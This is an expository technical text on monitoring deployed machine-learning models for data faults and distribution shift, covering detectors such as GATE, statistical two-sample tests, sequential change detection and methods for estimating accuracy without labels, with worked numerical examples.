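*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes data faults that Meta encountered with models that retrain automatically on recent data. Retraining makes these faults more dangerous because the model often learns from the faulty data before engineers can repair it. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the fault, because those data contain it too. But blocking every doubtful update would leave the deployed model out of date.

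The company already had schema checks, but they did not reliably catch the faults that harmed its models. It also encouraged engineers to set an alert for any feature whose completeness fell by more than 30%. This produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took months and the best threshold varied between datasets. They eventually gave up on the method.

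Shankar and colleagues then developed partition summarisation. The system stores a few statistics for each feature in each partition of the data, here a single day, and compares today's summary with those of many individual earlier days. Comparing Saturday only with Friday could raise an alarm every week, but with separate daily summaries the system can find that this Saturday resembles earlier Saturdays.

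Their detector, GATE, works in four steps:

1. It computes six statistics for each feature: completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of distinct values, share of the most common value, and the distance between today's distribution and yesterday's.
2. It converts each statistic to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its recent average. If completeness has averaged 98% over the past week with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a value of 90% has a z-score of −10.
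3. It groups features whose statistics tend to move together and averages the sizes of their z-scores within each group, so that one change in viewing habits doesn't count hundreds of times.
4. It measures the distance from today's list of averages to the most similar earlier days without known failures, and raises an alert if the distance is unusually large.

The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines, each with about 30 days of data and more than 20,000 features. They counted a day as corrupt if the model's loss or calibration error rose past a threshold, or if clicks fell sharply. They repeated the test with three sets of thresholds to cover failures from mild to severe. They set each detector's alert threshold to catch 90% of the corrupt days, then measured its precision. Compared with an earlier method that also matched each day with similar past days, GATE's precision was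 on average 2.9 times as high on the first pipeline and 1.3 times as high on the second. The paper's headline figure of 2.1 is the average of the two.

GATE did better in the comparison, but the evidence is limited. Depending on the definition of failure, the first pipeline had only about 5 to 10 corrupt days and the second about 13 to 18. The researchers also chose the alert thresholds with hindsight, whereas an operator must set one before knowing which days will be corrupt.

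Failures were also far more common than in the 1-in-100 example. On the first pipeline, between 17% and 33% of days were corrupt, so an alarm that went off every day would have had that same precision. Precision measured there does not carry over to a pipeline with rare faults. For example, a detector with 90% recall and 60% precision when a third of days are corrupt would have only 3% precision if one day in 100 were corrupt, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

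The definition of a corrupt day also includes both data faults and population changes, since either can reduce recorded clicks. GATE can reasonably stop an update for inspection in both cases, but the test doesn't show that it can distinguish between them.

In one case, GATE's groups did help engineers find out why a model had performed badly for several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them had at least one unusual statistic. Many features in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed to a sound-related bug. The method needs at least a week of history before its alerts are useful, and Shankar and colleagues suggest simpler checks until then and for models with few features.

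### How teams live with alerts

Practitioners elsewhere describe the same pattern as Meta's engineers. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* found that false alarms led engineers to silence alerts, which could hide real drops in performance. One interviewee said people were "getting bombed with these alerts." This alert fatigue was typical of on-call shifts, when one engineer is responsible for the pipelines for 7 or 14 days and needs to know each one well enough to judge which alerts matter.

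*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Respondents also reported alert fatigue and extra work, and found it hard to set thresholds when they first installed monitoring tools. Naveed and colleagues connect these complaints, since thresholds chosen during setup affect whether later alerts are useful. All this evidence is self-reported, so it shows that the problem is common, but not how many real faults teams have missed because of it.

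*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports that engineers often put alerts on every feature and prediction, and that those who took over from a colleague had trouble interpreting the colleague's alert limits. Some teams considered commercial monitoring services that need no handwritten limits, but complained that they could not interpret the statistics or act on them. Shankar and colleagues cite a similar industrial case in which most teams ignored validation alerts, partly because the alerts did not identify the broken rows or columns.

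Some teams try to reduce the number of alerts that demand immediate attention. Deequ lets an engineer issue a warning when the number of new rows is three standard deviations from normal and an error when it is four, so only the larger deviation stops the pipeline. One company in the 2022 interviews used another model to find alerts that people tended to ignore, such as one that staff had ignored 45% of the roughly 1,000 times it went off. Ignored alerts are a useful place to start, but tired engineers ignore correct alerts too, so a team has better grounds for deleting an alert if it records what each investigation found.

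## Statistical tests for a changed distribution

Two batches of data always differ a little by chance. A statistical test measures the difference between a current batch and the reference data, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The operator doesn't have to guess a limit for each field, such as "at most 30% zeros", because the limit follows from the amount of data. Like schema checks, these tests need no labels.

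### The two-sample question

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both batches come from the same distribution, P_R(X*) = P_E(X*). Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a significance level α, often 5%.
2. Calculate a test statistic, a number that is small when the batches are alike and large when they differ.
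3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

The significance level limits the rate of false alarms. A test's power, the probability that it detects a real change, depends on the size of the change and the amount of data. If a test raises no alarm, the batch may just have been too small for it to detect a change.

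The test works on the recorded features X*, so a rejection can come from either a population change or a data fault. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from banking. A scorecard, a model that scores loan applicants, treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then looks up everyone's credit record for marketing, which adds an enquiry to each record. Every applicant now appears riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The test detects the increase in enquiries, but an analyst has to find the cause.

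### Tests for a single feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits features whose values have an order, such as age or number of plays. Let F(x) be the share of records with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches:

D = max over x of |F_R(x) − F_E(x)|.

With n reference records and m current ones, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). The failed join raised the share of users with zero plays from 20% to 60%, so D is 0.4. With 1,000 records in each batch, the threshold is 0.061, so the test easily detects this fault, which the schema's range rule missed.

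Categories without an order, such as payment methods, call for Pearson's chi-square test. Suppose that 1,000 reference customers paid by card, invoice and PayPal in the proportions 50/30/20, and 1,000 current customers in the proportions 40/30/30. Pooling the batches gives 45/30/25, so without a real change one would expect about 450, 300 and 250 customers in each batch. The statistic adds up the squared differences from these counts:

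χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 2 × 50²/450 + 2 × 50²/250 ≈ 31.1.

The 5% critical value for two batches and three categories is 5.99, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. With only 100 customers in each batch, the same percentages would give a statistic of 3.1, which could easily arise by chance.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use another measure, the population stability index (PSI). With q_j for the reference share of category j and p_j for its current share,

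PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j).

Analysts first divide a numerical feature, such as income, into ranges called bins. For the payment methods above, the calculation is:

| Payment method | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Invoice | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| PayPal | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a bank takes no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigates when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the model when it is higher. Under this rule, the bank would ignore the change in payment methods, even though the chi-square test showed that the change was far too large to be due to chance.

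In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the name and thresholds of the population stability index to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis. They point out that the thresholds are not tied to a defined size of shift or to the random variation between samples. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) likewise objects that banks use the thresholds without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

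How large a PSI must be to indicate a changed distribution depends on the sample size. If the reference shares are exact and the population has not changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where n is the number of current customers. For three categories, the 5% limit on PSI is then 5.99/n, which is 0.006 for 1,000 customers and 0.12 for 50. A PSI of 0.063 is therefore about ten times the limit for 1,000 customers but only about half the limit for 50.

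Potgieter and colleagues simulated how sample size affects the population stability index (PSI), using ten equal bins. When the population had not changed, 24% of samples of 50 customers had a PSI of at least 0.25. After a shift equal to a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 customers but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They present the 0.03% as a failure to detect a moderate shift, although an accurate measurement of 0.1 should be below 0.25. The more serious problem is that if lenders rebuild their models when the PSI reaches 0.25, the same shift would often make a small lender rebuild but almost never a large one.

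Empty categories are also a problem for the PSI. When the music service introduces bank transfers, their reference share is zero, so the PSI becomes infinite. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues use leaves out any category with no current customers, so it can understate the change when a category disappears.

Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measures that do not depend on the number of customers. One is the average of an effect size for each category, |p_j − q_j| / √(q_j(1 − q_j)), weighted by the reference shares. Based on their own simulated examples, they propose that an average above 0.1 matters in practice. The payment methods score 0.15, so the change is important by this rule of thumb but not by the PSI rule. Neither threshold is based on a calculation of harm to the model.

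Their other suggestion, the overlap Σ min(p_j, q_j), is easier to relate to harm. For the payment methods it is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, so the two mixes differ by 10% of customers. If the model's error rate for each payment method stays the same and lies between 5% and 20%, the total error can rise by at most 10% × 15 = 1.5 percentage points.

Potgieter and colleagues instead test the null hypothesis that no category has moved by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. The test's limit depends on the sample size and the number of categories. The bank still has to decide how much change it can accept, but it states that choice openly, in units managers understand.

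### Comparing several features together

Suppose a faulty job shuffles the column for minutes listened, so that each user gets someone else's value. This changes which values of minutes and plays occur together but not the distribution of either column, so testing each column separately does not detect the fault.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives two records a similarity close to 1 if they are alike and close to 0 if they are far apart. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale of distance. Then

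MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the current data − 2 × average k between the two.

Suppose half of all users have low plays and low minutes, coded (0, 0), and the other half have high plays and high minutes, coded (1, 1). After the shuffle, the four combinations of low and high are equally common. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within the reference data, 0.468 within the current data and 0.468 between them, so MMD² is 0.10. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

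A permutation test checks whether an MMD of this size could be due to chance. The software pools the records, divides them at random into two new batches, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of random divisions whose MMD is at least as large as that of the original batches. According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), the test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any sample size, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of records. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that 200 permutations require 201 calculations, and offers a test that is hundreds of times faster but has somewhat less power.

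Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label every reference record 0 and every current record 1, shuffle them together, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be close to 50%, the rate expected from chance. With 1,000 held-out records, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Their formula for power implies that a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would detect the change 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out records, but only 26% with 100.

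The accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD, and the classifier also helps engineers locate the change. After the failed join, the rule "zero plays means new" is right for 60% of new records and 80% of old ones. That is an accuracy of 70%, so the engineer knows to check the play count. But engineers have to leave out dates and account numbers that increase over time, or the classifier will separate old from new perfectly even when nothing important has changed.

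### Images and text

A single pixel means little, so testing images pixel by pixel is inefficient. Engineers usually test a shorter description of each image, such as the deployed model's class probabilities or the internal features it uses to calculate them.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made the best-known early comparison of these approaches. They used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, or removing some images of one class, and varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected. When they ran one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per dimension, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. The table gives the share of cases in which each method detected the change:

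| What the method compared | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, one test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Old and new images, by classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's own outputs worked best overall, and a deployed model already produces them. Earlier theory supported this method only for label shift, but it also worked on many other changes. The classifier did poorly with few images because it needs some of them for training.

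The averages combine very different detection rates. With 100 images, the tests on class probabilities detected strong rotations and shifts in 70% of cases, but the removal of images from one class in only 7%. Changes to a tenth of the images were also much harder to detect than changes to all of them. The experiments used small images and networks of that period, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

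A test on outputs misses any change that leaves the outputs the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case where one feature moves applicants towards higher risk and another moves them towards lower risk, so the average predicted risk stays the same. An analyst who checks only that average would wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

Engineers can apply the same tests to text after a language model has turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Classifier tests also work on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied theirs to conference papers from different research areas, and it distinguished all five pairs of areas in nearly every trial.

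### Window size and delay

Data often arrive one record at a time, so the monitoring software collects them into windows and tests each window. If the reference data are plentiful, the 5% critical value for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is about 1.36/√m for a window of m records, or 0.34 for 16 records and 0.17 for 64. Halving the smallest detectable difference requires four times as many records. A drone that takes one picture a second would fill the smaller window in 16 seconds and the larger one in 64.

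In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) studied this trade-off with two open-source monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They trained three networks to classify aerial scenes from one dataset and applied them to two others with matching classes. The shift reduced accuracy in every case. On one of the new datasets, the accuracy of ResNet-18, the smallest network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, while that of a vision transformer fell only from 98.8% to 91.5%. They then ran four tests from each library on the networks' internal features, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

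Detection generally improved with window size, by varying amounts. With ResNet-18 on that dataset, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, flagged most shifted windows even at 16 images. NannyML's test based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, rarely flagged small windows but improved with larger ones. The same test could also perform differently with another network or dataset, so operators should try it on the changes they expect in use.

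The main results count only windows that contained shifted images. A detector that flagged every window would score 100%, so readers also need the false-alarm rates to tell which detector is best. The study also timed the calculations and found that the libraries differed in speed even on the same test. Alibi-Detect's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, ran faster than NannyML's. These times exclude the wait for a window to fill, which depends on the application and may be far longer than the calculation.

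### Detecting a single unusual input

A batch's distribution can change even when no single record is unusual. After the failed join, each zero is an ordinary value, and only the number of zeros is suspicious. Conversely, one black photograph among 10,000 normal ones hardly changes the distribution, but the model's answer for that photograph is worthless.

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how unlike the training data it seems, and inputs with high scores can go to a fallback. A simple score uses the model's highest class probability, which in theory should be lower for unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the model's internal features for an input lie from their usual values, allowing for their normal spread.

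Almansour and Tonguz also tested six such methods from a third library, PyTorch-OOD. For ResNet-18 on the same pair of datasets, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was between 83% and 88%, so at that setting the scores barely separated familiar images from shifted ones. The methods were fast, taking between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image. The model still classified 84% of the shifted images correctly, so rejecting all of them would have discarded far more right answers than wrong ones.

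Scores that are weak evidence of a shift in single images can be strong evidence when averaged over a batch. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.75 means that the shift moves the average score by about 0.95 standard deviations. The average of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same shift moves it by nearly four of its own standard deviations. A drone could therefore detect the change in conditions within 16 pictures.

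### Checking a stream continuously

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run of a test. An operator who repeats the test on new data every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the daily results are independent. Sequential methods account for repeated checking and combine evidence from successive observations.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954. Let z_t be the number of standard deviations by which the average number of plays on day t falls below its usual value. The software updates a running total,

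S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a lasting drop of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average and sets off an alarm after about nine days. A rule that waits for a single day three standard deviations from normal would probably miss it for much longer.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the window length automatically. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as whether each user has zero plays, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at many possible dividing points. For parts of n₀ and n₁ values, it discards the older part if the averages differ by at least

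√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

and δ controls the rate of false alarms. With δ = 5%, 1,000 older values and 100 newer ones, the limit is 0.25, so a jump from 20% zeros to 60% easily exceeds it. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. But once the software has discarded the older values, the faulty data become the new normal, so an operator who ignores the alarm may not get another.

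Designers of methods such as CUSUM usually control the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. This average can hide a high risk of early false alarms. A procedure that is equally likely to raise its first false alarm on day 1 or day 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000 days, but half of its users get a false alarm on the first day. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) argues that controlling the average is not enough and proposes instead to limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs.

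Test martingales provide such a limit. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain them through an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. The bets are fair or worse if nothing has changed, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. Ville's inequality then states that the probability of the gambler's wealth M_t ever reaching 1/α is at most α:

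P(M_t ≥ 1/α for any t) ≤ α.

An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring continues (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026).

Suppose the gambler stakes 20% of the money on each new value being above the reference median. A correct bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8, so the average multiplier is 1 when half of all values are above the median. If a change raises that share to 70%, the wealth grows by about 6% per value and reaches 100 after about 76 values. But after 1,000 such bets under normal conditions, the wealth will typically have shrunk by about 2% per bet. Recovering that loss takes about 336 more values after the change, so the longer a model has worked well, the longer this monitor takes to detect a change.

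Liu and colleagues address this by dividing the initial money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. They prove that the detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and that no method with the same control of false alarms can do fundamentally better. In experiments on simulated data and artificially corrupted photographs, their method detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times as fast as earlier martingales did.

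A test's ability to detect a shift also depends on its reference data. Standard conformal martingales rank each new score among all the scores so far, so data from after a change gradually join the reference data and begin to look normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports that these martingales cannot detect a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the monitored data are consistent with one another. Even when the shift began early in deployment and lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of runs.

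Liu and colleagues use a fixed reference set instead and charge the gambler a small fee on every bet to cover possible errors in that set. With 1,000 reference scores and a standard 95% error margin, the fee cancels the profit from any change that moves the average rank of new scores by less than about 4.3 percentage points, so such a change can go undetected indefinitely. The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the reference set being representative. Allowing for the 5% chance that it is not raises a nominal false-alarm limit of 1% to almost 6%.

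### Significant, harmful and invisible changes

As with the three-standard-deviation rule, false alarms add up when a team tests many features separately. If it tests 200 unchanged features at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false alarms in every round. The Bonferroni correction tests each feature at the 0.025% level instead, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5%. The stricter level also reduces the power of each test. With 1,000 records per batch, the limit for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic rises from 0.061 to about 0.095, so the team will miss some smaller changes.

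Large batches create the opposite problem, because the tests then detect trivial differences. With a million records on each side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit is about 0.002, so the test would flag a rise in zero play counts from 20% to 20.2%. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and 50.5% male later. With 100,000 customers, the p-value was 0.15%, although few bankers would worry about the difference. Such an alarm correctly reports that the populations differ, but it wastes as much of the analyst's attention as a false one.

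Most of these calculations also assume that the records are independent. Consecutive pictures from a drone may all show the same field, so 64 of them contain much less information than 64 pictures from different places. A test that assumes independence can flag a drone's normal flight over one large field as a change. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data to later research.

Even a substantial change can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues divided an existing collection of object photographs by viewing angle, using the first half-turn as reference data and the second as new data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a significant but harmless difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

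To judge whether a change matters, "Failing Loudly" proposes having people label the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's answers on those. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but someone must be able to supply them quickly. A lender cannot do this for loans that will take a year to default or be repaid. The selected images are also the least typical, so the model may do better on the rest of the batch.

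Concept drift can do serious harm without changing the inputs. In the earlier example of the rival's cheaper plan, none of these tests would have found anything unusual at any sample size.

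## Estimating accuracy when labels are late or missing

An operator needs labels to count a model's wrong predictions, because drift tests on inputs only detect changes in those inputs. Labels often come late. A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until the monthly statement arrives. A lender doesn't know that a one-year loan was sound until the borrower has made the last payment. Doctors may take weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and untested patients never get one. Until enough labels arrive, the operator can only estimate the model's accuracy, from unlabelled data alone or with a few labels.

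### Why unlabelled data are not enough

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about what has changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove this with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the operator has perfect knowledge of the reference data, P_R(X,Y), and of the current inputs, P_E(X).
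2. The model's current error rate is Σ P_E(x) P_E(Y ≠ f(x) | x), summed over all x.
3. The operator knows P_E(x) and the predictions f(x). Without current labels, however, there is no evidence about P_E(Y|X), which may have changed in any way.
4. Many versions of P_E(Y|X) fit the operator's data equally well, and they give different error rates.

The operator can therefore work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption narrows P_E(Y|X) down to one possibility. Anyone who knew P_E(Y|X) could also build the best possible model for the new data, so estimating accuracy and building that model are in general equally hard.

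Suppose a clinic's model predicts influenza for every patient with a cough. Among 1,000 reference patients, 260 coughed, and 80 of those did not have influenza. Of the other 740, 20 had it. The model was wrong about 100 patients, or 10%. Now half of all patients cough. If the clinic has begun to admit more people with coughs (covariate shift), the error rates among patients with and without coughs are unchanged, and the model is wrong about 500 × 80/260 + 500 × 20/740 ≈ 167 patients in 1,000. If influenza has spread (label shift), half of the patients now have it. The model still gets 10% of both infected and uninfected patients wrong, or 100 in 1,000. The inputs are the same in both cases, so a method that correctly estimates a 16.7% error rate from them in the first case will be wrong in the second.

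### Importance weighting

Importance weighting normally assumes covariate shift, under which the model is wrong about each kind of input as often as before. Each labelled reference example gets the weight w(x) = P_E(x) / P_R(x), and the estimated error is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i],

where 1[…] equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. After the music service's advertising campaign, long-standing subscribers fell from 90% of users to 60%, so their weight is 0.67. Recent subscribers rose from 10% to 40%, so theirs is 4. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.67 × 5% + 0.1 × 4 × 20% = 11%, as in the earlier forecast.

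With many features, nobody can list all the groups. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe how to get the weights from a classifier that separates current records from reference ones. If it gives a record with features x a probability h(x) of being current, then

w(x) = (n_R / n_E) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)),

where n_R and n_E are the sizes of the two batches. With 1,000 records in each, 400 of the 500 recent subscribers are current, so h is 0.8 and the weight is again 4.

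Large weights make the estimate unstable. In this example, 100 recent subscribers account for 40% of the total weight, and the 1,000 weighted records are only about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot correct for inputs missing from the reference data, such as customers who pay by bank transfer. The estimate is also wrong under concept drift, or when a broken join has changed what a recorded zero means.

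### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Confidence is calibrated if the model is right in about 80% of cases where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level. The average confidence on a new batch is then a good estimate of accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers usually correct their probabilities using labelled reference data. In temperature scaling, for example, they divide the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. However, a correction that works on the reference data may not work on the current data.

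Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates error using only a confidence threshold, t. The operator chooses t so that the share of reference cases with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on the reference data. The estimated error on new data is the share of new cases below t. If a model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 reference cases, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 had confidence below 0.72, then t is 0.72. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated error is 18%. This estimate is correct if the model is wrong about 180 of the new cases, even if they are not the same 180 that fell below the threshold.

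Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy on unlabeled data as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that this share matches the model's accuracy on labeled data from before the shift, but the two may stop matching afterward. In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the new data no longer contain the clearest examples of each class. More generally, ATC fails when a model is highly confident in wrong predictions.

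Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate precision and recall. Suppose the music service's model flags 100 users, each with a calibrated cancellation probability of 0.7, and does not flag another 900, each with a probability of 0.1. The operator should expect 70 correct flags, 30 false ones and 90 missed cancellations. The estimated precision is 70%, recall is 44% (70/160) and accuracy is 88%.

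Covariate shift can make this calculation inaccurate. For example, the users with a score of 0.7 might once have been half long-standing subscribers, of whom 60% cancelled, and half recent subscribers, of whom 80% cancelled. If recent subscribers now make up 80% of the users with that score, the correct probability is 76%. Białek and colleagues' method, PAPE, repeats the calibration for each new batch, with importance weights on the reference examples, and so would change 0.7 to 0.76. It uses the recalibrated probabilities only to estimate performance and doesn't change the model's predictions. It makes the same assumptions as importance weighting, and needs enough reference data to estimate both the weights and the calibration, which becomes harder as the number of features grows.

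### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points. The share of new cases on which they disagree serves as the estimate of error:

estimated error = (1/m) Σ 1[f(x_j) ≠ f′(x_j)], over the m new cases.

This works if the training procedure produces well-calibrated predictions on the new data, but it fails when the models make the same mistakes. For example, if a failed join erases the plays of some active users, two models that have both learned to treat zero plays as a sign of cancellation will agree about every one of those users.

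*Dis²*, an earlier worst-case method, trains a second classifier to agree with the deployed model on reference data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data, then uses the result to set a lower limit on the model's accuracy. *ODD* (2025) refines this method. Its limit is closer to the true accuracy on average, but more often exceeds it. An operator who wants a cautious figure may prefer the looser limit from *Dis²*.

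*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods rely only on evidence from the model under evaluation, whose behaviour becomes biased under shift. It adds guidance from a large pretrained model. Independent evidence should help with mistakes specific to the deployed model, although the impossibility result still applies.

### How far off the estimates are

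Garg and colleagues compared these methods on images and text. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Their version of importance weighting uses only the model's confidence, not the full inputs.

| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
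| ImageNet photographs, artificial damage | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Photographs of living things, familiar subgroups | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Photographs of living things, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

In the last row, each class contained kinds of animal that were absent from training. ATC was still the best method, but its estimates were typically off by 14.5 points, which makes them of little use for deciding whether to keep a model running.

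On tables of census data, Białek and colleagues found a different order. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015 for five prediction tasks in each US state, used 2016 as reference data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of model and dataset. They measured each method's average miss in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation in a batch of that size. These are five of the eight methods:

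| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated probabilities, unweighted | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even someone who knew the model's expected accuracy exactly would miss by about 0.8 standard errors because of chance variation within batches, so PAPE is close to the limit. Its lead over importance weighting is small in practice. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is 0.9 percentage points, and PAPE's lead averaged less than a tenth of a point. The lead was larger where performance had changed a lot. Where performance had hardly changed, assuming no change was accurate enough. Three of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

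Both rankings can change with the data. In tests on synthetic data, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the order depended heavily on the case. *ALSA* (2025) tested two versions of a newer method on variants of one image collection. On one variant, the better version was off by 0.6 points and ATC by 4.6. On another, made up of artificially damaged images, ATC was off by 2.3 points and the two new versions by 4.2 and 5.1.

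A method can also estimate accuracy well but other measures poorly, especially when some classes are rare. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrated each class separately and averaged several estimators. Across three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, their accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, against 4.9 for the best existing method. Their estimates were off by 14.8 points for F1 and 24.1 for precision. Existing methods did worse, at 20.6 and 27.3, but a clinic could not rely on any of these precision estimates. The team also used different combinations of estimators for different tasks and measures, and an operator would have to choose the combination in advance.

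### What a random audit costs and buys

An audit sample is a random selection of current cases for which someone finds the true label. It requires no assumption about covariate shift, label shift or concept drift, because the labels come from the current data. With n labels and an error rate e, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). At an error rate of 10%, the margin is 5.9 percentage points with 100 labels, 2.9 with 400 and 1.5 with 1,600. If each label takes five minutes, 400 labels take about 33 hours.

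Even a small audit compares well with the label-free methods. With labels for 100 randomly chosen examples, the accuracy estimate is off by at most about 4 points on average, regardless of the model's error rate or what has changed. ATC was off by less than that on several of the image shifts but by 14.5 points on the new subgroups. An operator who can afford 100 labels a month can therefore check accuracy in the cases where the label-free estimate is least reliable.

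The margin applies only to the overall error. If 5% of users belong to a certain group, an audit of 400 contains about 20 of them, and at an error rate of 10%, the group's margin is 13 percentage points. Estimates for rare outcomes are even less certain. When one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, an audit of 1,000 payments finds about one fraud, which is far too few to estimate how many frauds the model misses.

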